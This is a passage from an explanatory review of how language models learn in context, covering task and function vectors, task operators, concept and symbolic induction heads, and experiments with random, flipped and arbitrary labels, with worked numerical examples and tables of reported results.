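Hendel and colleagues call the layers that produce their vector a "learning algorithm" and compare the vector to the parameters of a fitted function. They don't present it as evidence for retrieval, nor do they explain how the model computes it. In linear regression, a fitted weight is also a compact summary of the demonstrations. A network that found the weight 2 from the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and stored it at the last token would pass their test, because researchers could move the weight into a prompt without demonstrations and the network would still multiply each query by 2.

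*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that task vectors can arise in networks that learn in context by gradient descent. The paper analyzes transformers with linear attention on regression prompts, where each demonstration consists of an input token, an arrow token and an output token. At certain solutions where the training loss has zero gradient, the layers perform a variant of gradient descent, and the first layer joins each input to its output and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at every arrow. The weights of the networks trained in the paper closely matched this structure.

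The vector at an arrow has the form

(α₁ Σ βᵢxᵢ, α₂ Σ βᵢyᵢ)

where the βᵢ are learned weights and α₁ and α₂ are constants. Dong and colleagues argue that when someone inserts this vector into a prompt without demonstrations, it acts as a single artificial demonstration. If both constants are 1 and both demonstrations in the regression example have a weight of 0.5, the artificial demonstration is (1.5, 3). It lies on the same line, y = 2x. One gradient step from a weight of 0, with a step size of 1/1.5², takes the weight to 2 and gives the right answer of 6 for the query 3.

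This network has a working task vector but no list of known tasks to choose from. The proof shows that a compact vector is compatible with gradient descent. It covers only a simplified architecture in which tokens can attend in both directions, so it doesn't show that language models form their vectors this way.

### How the demonstrations add up

An FV averaged over many prompts gives little information about how the demonstrations in any one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore compute an FV for each prompt from the outputs of the FV heads at its last token. Next, they restrict attention so that the last token can use only the query and one demonstration, which gives a separate vector vᵢ for each demonstration. Finally, they test whether a weighted sum can reproduce the full vector:

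v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_nv_n

Each weight is tied to a position in the prompt and shared across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model, the mean cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual function vector was at least 0.925. Inserting the sum into prompts without demonstrations also recovered most of the accuracy that the actual function vector produced. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, the cosine similarities ranged from 0.846 to 0.965.

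The cosines are high partly because FVs for the same task are similar to one another. When Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each prompt's FV from the demonstration vectors of other prompts, the mean cosine was still often 0.80–0.85. The right demonstrations gave a clearly better fit, with an R² of at least 0.875 against 0.70–0.80 in many of the mismatched tests. But much of a task's FV is the same whichever demonstrations the prompt contains.

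The weights are more revealing when some demonstrations are ambiguous. In a past-tense task, "let: let" fits both forming the past tense and copying the input, while "make: made" fits only the past tense. With unambiguous demonstrations in positions 2 and 4 of five, the fitted weights in Gemma 2 2B were:

| Position | 1 | 2 (unambiguous) | 3 | 4 (unambiguous) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations isolated from each other | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
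| Normal attention between demonstrations | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When the demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, the last one had the largest weight even though it was ambiguous. With normal attention, the two unambiguous ones dominated. In prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention on demonstrations when all ten were isolated from each other and 61% under normal attention.

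This is unlike the simplest construction for gradient descent, in which a head weights each demonstration by how similar its input is to the query. The FV heads seem to weight demonstrations more by how clearly they identify the task. To check the role of the query, Wang and colleagues replaced the signal that directs the last token's attention with one from an altered prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, the FV worked much worse when the altered prompt contained demonstrations of an unrelated task, while changing the query did less harm. Capitalization was the main exception.

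However, the attention signal that directs the heads to gather the demonstrations may not need to be specific to the task. In an exploratory test, Wang and colleagues took this signal from prompts in which every answer repeated its input, and the resulting FVs often worked nearly as well as the originals. They suggest that a broad range of signals may be enough to direct the heads.

### Summed likelihoods and summed gradients

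Either retrieval or gradient descent could produce a sum that gives more weight to unambiguous demonstrations. Wang and colleagues don't test this directly, so the comparison below is an inference from how the two methods work.

A Bayesian choosing between the past-tense rule and the copying rule adds up log-likelihood ratios. If "made" is 100 times as likely under the past-tense rule as under the copying rule, the demonstration "make: made" adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the log odds of the past-tense rule. The demonstration "let: let" adds nothing because it is equally likely under both rules.

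For gradient descent, suppose the model applies a fraction w of the change from present to past tense, so that w = 0 copies the verb and w = 1 gives the full past tense. Let d be the size of the change, which is 0 for "let" and 1 for "make". The loss on one demonstration is ½(wd − d)². If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each demonstration adds 0.1d² to w.

| Demonstration | Added to the log odds of the past tense | Added to w |
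|---|---|---|
| let: let | 0 | 0 |
| make: made | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| set: set | 0 | 0 |
| take: took | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Total | 9.2 | 0.2 |

Each method adds one term per demonstration, and only the unambiguous demonstrations contribute. A function vector that is nearly a weighted sum therefore doesn't favor task retrieval over implicit optimization, or the reverse.

Formal models exist for both kinds of sum. Wang and colleagues prove that a one-layer attention model trained to choose between two known tasks should, at its optimum, assign the same vector to every unambiguous demonstration of a task and attend less to ambiguous ones. The gradient-descent networks of Dong and colleagues also form weighted sums, but their weights depend on a demonstration's position and not its content, so they would need an additional mechanism to favor unambiguous demonstrations.

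Attention also makes it hard to count demonstrations. A head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is closer to an average than a total, and 300 equally clear demonstrations could give much the same output as three. A Bayesian would be far more certain after 300, and a learner that took a fixed step for each demonstration would have moved much further. If accuracy keeps improving over hundreds of demonstrations, something else has to explain it, such as changes in how the demonstrations represent each other, or less noise in the average. This too is an inference, since Wang's tests stopped at 20 demonstrations.

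### The limits of one artificial demonstration

If a task vector acts as a single demonstration, it should fail on tasks that a single demonstration can't specify. With one demonstration (x′, y′), one step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the prediction

η y′(x′·x)

for a query x, where η is the step size. Whatever the query, this is a multiple of y′. The matrix that turns queries into predictions, ηy′x′ᵀ, has rank one.

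Suppose a task turns A into B, B into C, and C into A, and each letter has its own direction in the model's activations. Every positive multiple of y′ gives the same letter the highest score, and every negative multiple gives the highest score to one other letter, so the predictor can produce at most two of the three answers. Gradient descent could learn all three from three separate demonstrations.

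Dong and colleagues designed one-to-one mapping tasks and proved that no rank-one predictor can solve them. They report that task vectors also fail on these tasks in practical language models. They got better results across a range of tasks by inserting several vectors into prompts that still contained demonstrations.

The rank-one limit can't apply literally to every task in a language model. A rank-one predictor of the kind above could give at most two different capitals, but a country-capital vector works for many countries. The later layers must supply the individual capitals, so the vector needs to specify only the relation. For tasks like this, the analogy with a single demonstration works only if the model can draw on much more than that demonstration contains. The failures on one-to-one mappings are consistent with either explanation, since one artificial demonstration may be too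 little to learn the task from, or the model may have no single stored task to retrieve.

### What an added vector leaves out

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derive an exact formula for how the demonstrations change a head's output. Let u be the output with the demonstrations and u′ the output when the head can't attend to them. Then

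u = wu′ + b

where w is the share of attention that stays outside the demonstrations and b is the sum of the demonstrations' values, each multiplied by its attention weight. An equation of this form, with a multiplication and an addition, is called affine.

Suppose a head gives the demonstrations 75% of its attention, so w is 0.25, and suppose b is 3. If the head's output for a query is 8 without the demonstrations, it is 0.25 × 8 + 3 = 5 with them. If the output for another query is 4 without them, it is still 0.25 × 4 + 3 = 4 with them. The demonstrations lower the first output by 3 and leave the second unchanged, so adding the same vector to both outputs could not have this effect.

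The formula holds for any prompt, like the exact weight changes that Dherin and colleagues derived, so it can't show whether the model retrieves or optimizes. More usefully, Xiong and colleagues found that w and b are stable enough across queries to be averaged and reused without the demonstrations. They call the averaged values a task operator and apply it in every layer to the prompt's fixed formatting, the query and the tokens that the model generates.

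They compared the operator with earlier methods in four models on eight tasks. GSM8K and MATH500 consist of math problems, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Eight demonstrations | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 71.1 | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
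| Linguistic | 82.8 | 10.9 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| Uppercase | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| Reverse | 48.4 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 |
| Deduplicate | 37.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 |
| MATH500 | 28.8 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 28.2 | 25.4 |
| GPQA | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 |

Both kinds of vector recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on word-level tasks but little of it on Reverse, Deduplicate and GSM8K. The operator did far better on all three. On Reverse it beat real demonstrations, but only by four of 128 test questions. Demonstrations barely helped this model on MATH500 and GPQA, so there was little benefit for any method to recover.

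The FV results varied a lot between models. In Qwen3-8B, the FV reached 57.0% on Deduplicate, compared with 76.6% for real demonstrations. In Qwen3-4B, it scored 0% on translation, where the task vector scored 43.8%. Some of the FV's failures may therefore come from a poor fit between the method and a particular model rather than from a general limit on vectors.

Xiong and colleagues got clearer evidence that one location isn't enough by applying the operator to only some of the tokens. On Reverse in Qwen3-4B, the full operator scored 39.1%. Accuracy fell to 8.6% when the operator skipped the query tokens and to 18.0% when it skipped the generated tokens. Translation stayed at 66–67% in both cases. So for a task like translation, most of the effect comes from a few fixed positions, while for reversing a sequence it is spread over the input and output. These results describe the form of the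 task representation, but they don't show whether the model learned to reverse sequences from the prompt or in pretraining.

The team also tested longer prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. As they added demonstrations to a single prompt, the operator taken from it became more accurate on Reverse and Deduplicate and then less accurate, which they attribute to w approaching zero. Accuracy didn't fall when they instead averaged operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations on Deduplicate, this average outperformed an ordinary prompt that contained all 64. So at least some of the benefit of extra demonstrations doesn't depend on putting them in the same prompt, which suggests that they help partly by reducing noise in the estimate of the task.

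### Instructions use different heads

People can also specify a task with an instruction, such as "Name the capital of each country". If a model represented each task in only one way, instructions and demonstrations should produce the same vector through the same heads. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions and found that the heads they depend on only partly overlap with those used for demonstrations. The model might still retrieve the same knowledge in both cases, but the FV from demonstrations can't be its only representation of the task.

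## Concept induction heads: copying meanings from the prompt

A function vector can specify an operation, such as translating into English, but the model also needs a word to translate. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes attention heads that seem to supply it. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, which doesn't help when a French word and its English translation have no tokens in common. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or phrase, which the model can then express in another language.

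### Finding the heads

Language models often split rare words into several tokens. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, might become "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word begins, a head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w", while a head that copies the whole word should also raise the probability of "ax" one step later.

Feucht and colleagues use this difference to identify concept induction heads. Each prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, then a line break, the same random tokens again and the first token of the name. To corrupt the prompt, they replace everything before the line break, which removes the name the model is supposed to copy. They then patch in one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the name begins:

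concept copying score = average of [P(second token | corrupted prompt, head patched) − P(second token | corrupted prompt)]

The average is over 1,024 names. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the probability of the first random token. Every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B was scored.

Mostly different heads have high token copying and concept copying scores. The two scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models. The largest effects that heads had on the second of several random tokens were at most a third as large as those for names, so the concept heads don't just copy any string of tokens. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the token copying score correlated with attention to the next token to be copied (r = 0.63), and the concept copying score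 with attention to the last token of the upcoming name (r = 0.44). Earlier research suggests that models store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token.

Single heads have tiny effects, however. Llama-2-7B's top concept head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next-ranked head. Stronger evidence comes from removing or patching many heads at once.

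### Removing each kind of head

For the ablations, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts that list ten words, for example in French, and then list their English translations up to the tenth, which the model has to supply. Other versions ask for synonyms, antonyms or an exact copy of the list. The team replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

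| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy drops | Little effect |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little effect | Accuracy collapses |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can copy English words by meaning or token by token, so it can do without either kind of head.

When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token induction heads from Llama-2-7B and prompted it to repeat a sentence, the model paraphrased it instead. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this behavior to that of a patient with a brain injury who read "canary" as "parrot".

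The separation is less clear in some cases. In Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. That model was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of head may be partly fused. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense. In Llama-2-7B, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

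Other studies disagree about how much token induction heads matter beyond exact copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that removing a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32% and eliminated most of the benefit of demonstrations on language tasks. Some of that damage could come from heads that also contribute to the FV, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt controlled for. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that, in texts of 4,096 tokens, the harm from removing FV heads mostly leveled off at later positions, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing.

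More induction activity doesn't necessarily help, though. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences to the pretraining text of models with up to a billion parameters. The induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve.

### The word and the language

Suppose one prompt translates German into Russian and ends with "Buch" (book), and another translates French into English and ends with "enfant" (child). If concept heads carry the meaning and FV heads carry the target language, patching their outputs from the French prompt into the German one should have these effects:

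| Heads patched | Meaning | Language | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | book | Russian | книга |
| Concept heads | child | Russian | ребёнок |
| FV heads | book | English | book |

Feucht and colleagues found both effects, but not equally strongly in the same languages. They tested concept heads mainly by patching them from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one. When they patched about 80 heads, Llama-2-7B tended to give the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. Patching FV heads from the same Spanish-Italian prompt failed to switch the output to Italian. FV patching did work from French-English into German-Russian, where the model kept the German word's meaning but answered in English, but concept patching worked least well for this combination. The results support a division of labor between the two kinds of head, but they don't show that the heads carry fully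 independent signals that researchers can swap in any prompt.

The two groups of heads also overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has by far the highest FV score, although the correlation across all heads is weak. Removing FV heads damages translation too, which is expected if the model needs both the word and the language. Patching is therefore better evidence than ablation about what each kind of head contributes.

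*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025), a follow-up paper, gives more evidence that concept heads carry meaning. It combines the weights of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B into one matrix, uses that matrix to transform the hidden states of single words, and tests analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be "Beijing". Accuracy was 80% with the transformation and 47% with raw hidden states.

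In such a space, "capital of" is roughly a fixed vector that turns a country into its capital, so a model could apply an operation to an item by adding their vectors. This can't work for opposites, because the same vector would have to turn "possible" into "impossible" and "impossible" back into "possible". Adding a vector twice gets back to the starting point only if the vector is zero.

### Looking up an answer in the prompt

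Copying a meaning from the prompt is a kind of retrieval in which the model moves information that the prompt supplies, whereas in task retrieval the demonstrations identify a task stored in the weights. Translation seems to use both, since the prompt determines which word to translate and the weights supply its equivalent in the other language.

A model can retrieve correct answers from the prompt that it could not have learned in pretraining. If a prompt lists invented codes for countries and later asks for Peru's, an attention head can find the earlier pair and copy the code. The model doesn't have to find this mapping among the tasks it already knows or fit a predictor to the list.

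An exact lookup fails if the query isn't in the list, but the model could still use similar cases. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose that language models predict with a similarity-weighted average of the demonstrated answers:

ŷ = Σ K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the query, xᵢ and yᵢ are a demonstration's input and answer, and K measures how similar two inputs are. This gives a third explanation of in-context learning, alongside task retrieval and implicit optimization.

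Suppose a prompt labels film reviews with the nonsense words "foo" and "bar", and the query is a complaint about a dull plot. One demonstration, labeled "foo", has a similarity of 6 to the query. Two others, labeled "bar", have similarities of 3 and 1. A similarity-weighted average of the labels gives "foo" a weight of 0.6 and "bar" a weight of 0.4, so the answer is "foo". The model needs a good measure of similarity, which it can learn in pretraining, but it doesn't need to have learned the labeling task in advance.

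Han and colleagues also prove, under assumptions like those of Xie and colleagues, that this average approaches the Bayesian prediction as the number of demonstrations grows, up to an error that depends on how the task's text differs from pretraining text as a whole. More demonstrations don't reduce this error.

A test of the idea in GPT-J averaged the demonstrations' labels, using one attention head's weights on the demonstrations as the similarities. On film reviews, the best head's average matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time. Across six classification datasets, the average from a single head chosen for its overall performance matched 62–82% of the answers. The 89.2% somewhat overstates the support for the idea, because it comes from the best of 448 heads on a task with two possible labels. The match also doesn't show that the head produces the answer. Earlier layers might already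 have classified the query, and the head might then attend to demonstrations with the same label.

An average of the labels "Athens", "Tokyo" and "Lima" also can't produce "Ankara". Han and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't explain why models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations or tolerate random labels.

### The same sum as a gradient step

In the linear-attention construction, one gradient step from a weight of zero gives the prediction

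η Σ (xᵢ·x)yᵢ

where η is the step size. This is also a sum of demonstrated answers weighted by similarity, with the inner product xᵢ·x in place of K(x, xᵢ). If η equals 1/Σ(xᵢ·x), the two formulas are identical. A head that copies labels from similar demonstrations could therefore count as evidence for either explanation.

The two formulas can still make different predictions, because the average divides by a different total for each query, while gradient descent uses the same step size for all of them. With the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, they give:

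| Query | Right answer | One gradient step | Similarity-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 12 | 6.0 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 24 | 12.0 | 3.33 |

If all the similarities are positive, the average cannot exceed 4, the largest demonstrated answer. The gradient step gives a line that extends beyond the demonstrations. Queries outside the demonstrated range are therefore better for distinguishing the two methods than queries close to known examples.

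A single gradient step from a weight of zero can't show whether a model works with errors or with answers, because the two are equal at that point. A second step would use the errors that remain after the first, while the average always uses the original answers, so evidence that the model works with errors would have to come from later steps.

### Copying an abstract role

Some tasks require copying something more abstract than a word's meaning. In "lamp river lamp, cloud fork cloud, piano stone", the next word should be "piano". Averaging the demonstrations' answers, "lamp" and "cloud", can't produce "piano", because it appears in neither demonstration. But the model could copy the role these answers share, which is to repeat the first word of the group.

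Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this pattern, called ABA, and its counterpart ABB in Llama3-70B. The model scored 95% with two demonstrations made of arbitrary words. The team identified three groups of heads that seem to work in sequence:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each demonstration and mark the last one as a repeat of the first or the second.
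2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend to the last word of each demonstration and predict the role of the missing word.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the incomplete group, which here is "piano".

To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts in which the same word played different roles. For example, "lamp" ends both "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Patching the heads from the first two groups shifted the model toward the answer that the other rule would give. Removing the top heads from any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the right answer to zero. The outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract.

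Symbolic induction head scores correlated strongly with FV scores (0.82) but only weakly with the usual score for token induction heads (0.13). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same, and that a function vector may result from induction over abstract roles. However, they computed the FV scores on the same ABA and ABB tasks, so the overlap may be smaller for tasks such as naming capitals.

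Copying a role lets the model apply a pattern to words it has never seen in that pattern, without a gradient step or a stored answer for those words. But repeating an earlier word is a familiar kind of task, and a model that selected between two rules it had already learned would give the same answers.

Small networks can also solve the task differently. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. These networks developed symbol abstraction heads, but they selected the answer by rotating the residual stream instead of using the other two groups of heads. Swapping the role in the networks' activations switched the answer to the other rule nearly every time when training used at least 500 different tokens, but only 5% of the time when it used 100. With 100 tokens and ten rules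 instead of two, the figure rose to 95%. Networks without attention heads showed similar effects, so attention isn't the only way to learn such roles.

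## Shuffled, flipped and arbitrary labels

Researchers can test what a model takes from its demonstrations without examining its internals, by changing the labels and checking whether the model's answers change. The table shows four versions of a film-review prompt and the answer that each strict explanation predicts for the query "A warm, clever film".

| | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
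|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "The plot goes nowhere" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "Two hours of boredom" | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| "Funny and very moving" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| *Strict task retrieval* | positive | positive | positive | a guess |
| *Strict implicit optimization* | positive | a guess | negative | foo |

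In the random version, each label goes with one favorable and one unfavorable review, so a predictor fitted to the demonstrations can't learn a relationship between sentiment and label. A retrieval model can still recognize the task from the reviews and the two label words. The flipped and arbitrary versions combine known parts in a new way by changing which label goes with each familiar judgment.

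*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to flipped and unrelated labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. Its argument uses Dirichlet distributions, which work much like counts. Suppose pretraining is equivalent to seeing nine favorable reviews labeled "positive" and one labeled "negative". Eight favorable reviews labeled "negative" in the prompt would make the counts equal, and 16 would raise the probability of "negative" to 17/26, or 65%. Flipped answers therefore rule out strict retrieval, but not Bayesian inference with a prior that gives the reversed rule some probability.

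### Random labels

The early evidence favored retrieval. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They usually gave 16 demonstrations and used each model with both a direct method, which scores each label given the input, and a channel method, which scores the input given each label. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

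Other changes to the prompt reduced performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3–16 points in all but one combination of model and method. Using random English words as labels lowered the direct method's performance by 5–16 points but hardly affected the channel method. Demonstrations that did not pair inputs with labels were no better than no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mainly used the demonstrations to identify the kinds of input and answer, and did not learn new tasks in the strict sense of learning which label goes with which input.

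Random labels are a mild test, however, because in a two-class task about half of them are correct. When every label was wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification, although it still did better than without demonstrations. Even with random labels, it lost nearly 14 points on one dataset of financial texts. Several of the models also scored little better than guessing on many classification datasets with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

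### Flipped labels and larger models

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a harsher test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They flipped all the labels in prompts with 16 demonstrations per class but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped rule should score below 50%. Averaged over six datasets, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the model mostly, but not completely, followed the new rule. Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, while smaller models rarely scored below chance.

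Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with scale, but size can't be the whole explanation. With flipped labels, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing, while that of text-davinci-002, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, fell far below it. Training also made a difference, since Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on instructions, never did worse than guessing with flipped labels.

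Larger models also coped better with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". RTE, one of the harder tasks, asks whether one sentence follows from another. With eight demonstrations per class, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance on it, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above chance. Instruction tuning helped with arbitrary labels, even though it made models worse at following flipped ones. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the ordinary PaLM of that size by 9.6 points. These results show that large models can get the mapping from inputs to labels from the prompt.

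### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that in-context learning has two parts, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels but not which label goes with which input. Task learning is the ability to pick up that mapping. The researchers measured task recognition by accuracy with random labels. To measure task learning, they removed all hints about the task from the prompt and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these for each query because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

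The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels barely changed with model size or with the number of demonstrations, which ranged from 8 to 32. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight demonstrations, scored about 10 points above guessing. Accuracy with arbitrary labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

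The random-label measure depends on how well a model learns from labels as well as on recognition. A model that learns well from labels should become less certain of its answers when the labels are random, since random labels carry no information. Its accuracy might then stay flat even as its recognition improves, because the random labels also reduce accuracy more.

"Task learning" refers to a behavior and doesn't imply gradient descent. Pan and colleagues say that models might perform gradient descent on the demonstrations or might map the patterns in them back to concepts from pretraining, which they call an advanced form of task recognition. An attention head that copies labels from similar demonstrations could also produce the behavior. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that task recognition and task learning compete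 during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context performance.

### Accuracy can hide the effect of labels

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured both accuracy and the probabilities that models assign to the labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of demonstrations from zero up to the input limit. With random labels, the log-likelihood of the right label almost always fell if the model could do the task in the first place. For LLaMA-2-70B, it fell by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. A fall of 0.51, in natural logarithms, multiplies the typical probability of the right label by 0.6, which would take a probability of 0.90 to 0.54. In a two-class task, that would not change the model's answer, so accuracy would stay the same.

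To test a mapping that no model could have seen, the paper used private messages between two of its authors and asked models who had written each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. Pretraining text may well cover the idea of identifying an author by style, but not the styles of these two people. The result is therefore good evidence against retrieval from a fixed list of tasks, though a prior over writing styles could still explain it.

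Flipped labels had a more limited effect. The models learned to give the flipped answers more often than chance but were less certain than with the usual labels, and this difference leveled off with more demonstrations. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped only at first. Arbitrary labels were easier to learn than flipped ones but harder than the usual ones. The models' input limits were short by later standards, so the plateau may not persist with hundreds of demonstrations.

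Both strict explanations would have trouble accounting for a permanent plateau. If a Bayesian predictor gives the flipped rule any prior probability, consistent evidence should eventually outweigh the prior. Gradient descent should likewise keep reducing the error. One possible reason for a plateau is that attention heads average over the demonstrations, so adding more may not do more to counteract a fixed preference in the model's weights. Kossen and colleagues did not test this idea.

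They also changed the rule partway through the prompt, from usual to flipped labels or the reverse. After equal numbers of examples of each rule, the models' predictions favored the more recent one. This would be expected from a learner that gives older examples less weight, as in the coin-flip experiments, but not from one that weights all its data equally.

These four studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Min and colleagues mostly tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, gave them 16 demonstrations with labels that were often right by chance, and measured only how well they answered. Larger models, more demonstrations, consistently wrong labels and a measure of confidence each make the effect of the labels easier to see. Kossen and colleagues reject the claim that large models fully override what they learned in pretraining, but the 22.5% score of text-davinci-002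 also falls short of a full reversal. Some disagreement remains about small models. Kossen and colleagues dispute that small models ignore flipped labels, but the smallest models they tested had 7 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues tested models as small as 350 million.

### Attention heads for the two parts

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for each process. They studied six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. The main results are for Llama3-8B.

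Their method uses unembedding vectors. A model has one such vector for each token, and the inner product of that vector with the final hidden state determines how probable the token is. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" span a plane, and those for a larger set of labels span a larger subspace. Let *a* be a head's output at the last token, and *Pa* its projection onto this subspace. The two scores are

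recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average of [a·(u_right − u_wrong)] / ‖Pa‖

where the u's are the unembedding vectors of the right label and a wrong one, and the average runs over the wrong labels. As an example, let the vector for "positive" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "negative" (0, 1, 0), and let "positive" be the right answer.

| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score |
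|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 2) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 4) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The output (3, 3, 2) raises both labels equally, which helps the model answer with one of them but doesn't help it choose between them. The output (0.5, −0.5, 4) has the highest possible learning score in this example, although it separates the labels only half as much as (3, 1, 2). Dividing by the projection makes the score depend only on direction, so a head with a very small effect can rank near the top. The recognition score also ignores sign, so a head that lowered both labels by 3 would score as high as one that raised them by 3.

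The scores alone therefore don't show what the heads do, but ablations help. When Yang and colleagues removed the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama3-8B, the share of answers that belonged to the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy collapsed too, because an answer outside the set can't be right. Removing the top 3% of learning heads cut accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid answers by only about 10%. The model still usually answered with a valid label, but it chose the wrong one more often.

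They also added the heads' average outputs to prompts without demonstrations, as in the function-vector experiments. In classification, a vector from the recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level of ordinary in-context learning. A vector from the learning heads raised it less, except in the two Qwen models, where it worked equally well. When the task was to write a favorable or unfavorable film review, which a language model then rated, the learning heads' vector gave better reviews in most models. A short list of valid answers is most of what a model needs for classification, but it helps little in writing a review.

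### What the learning heads learn

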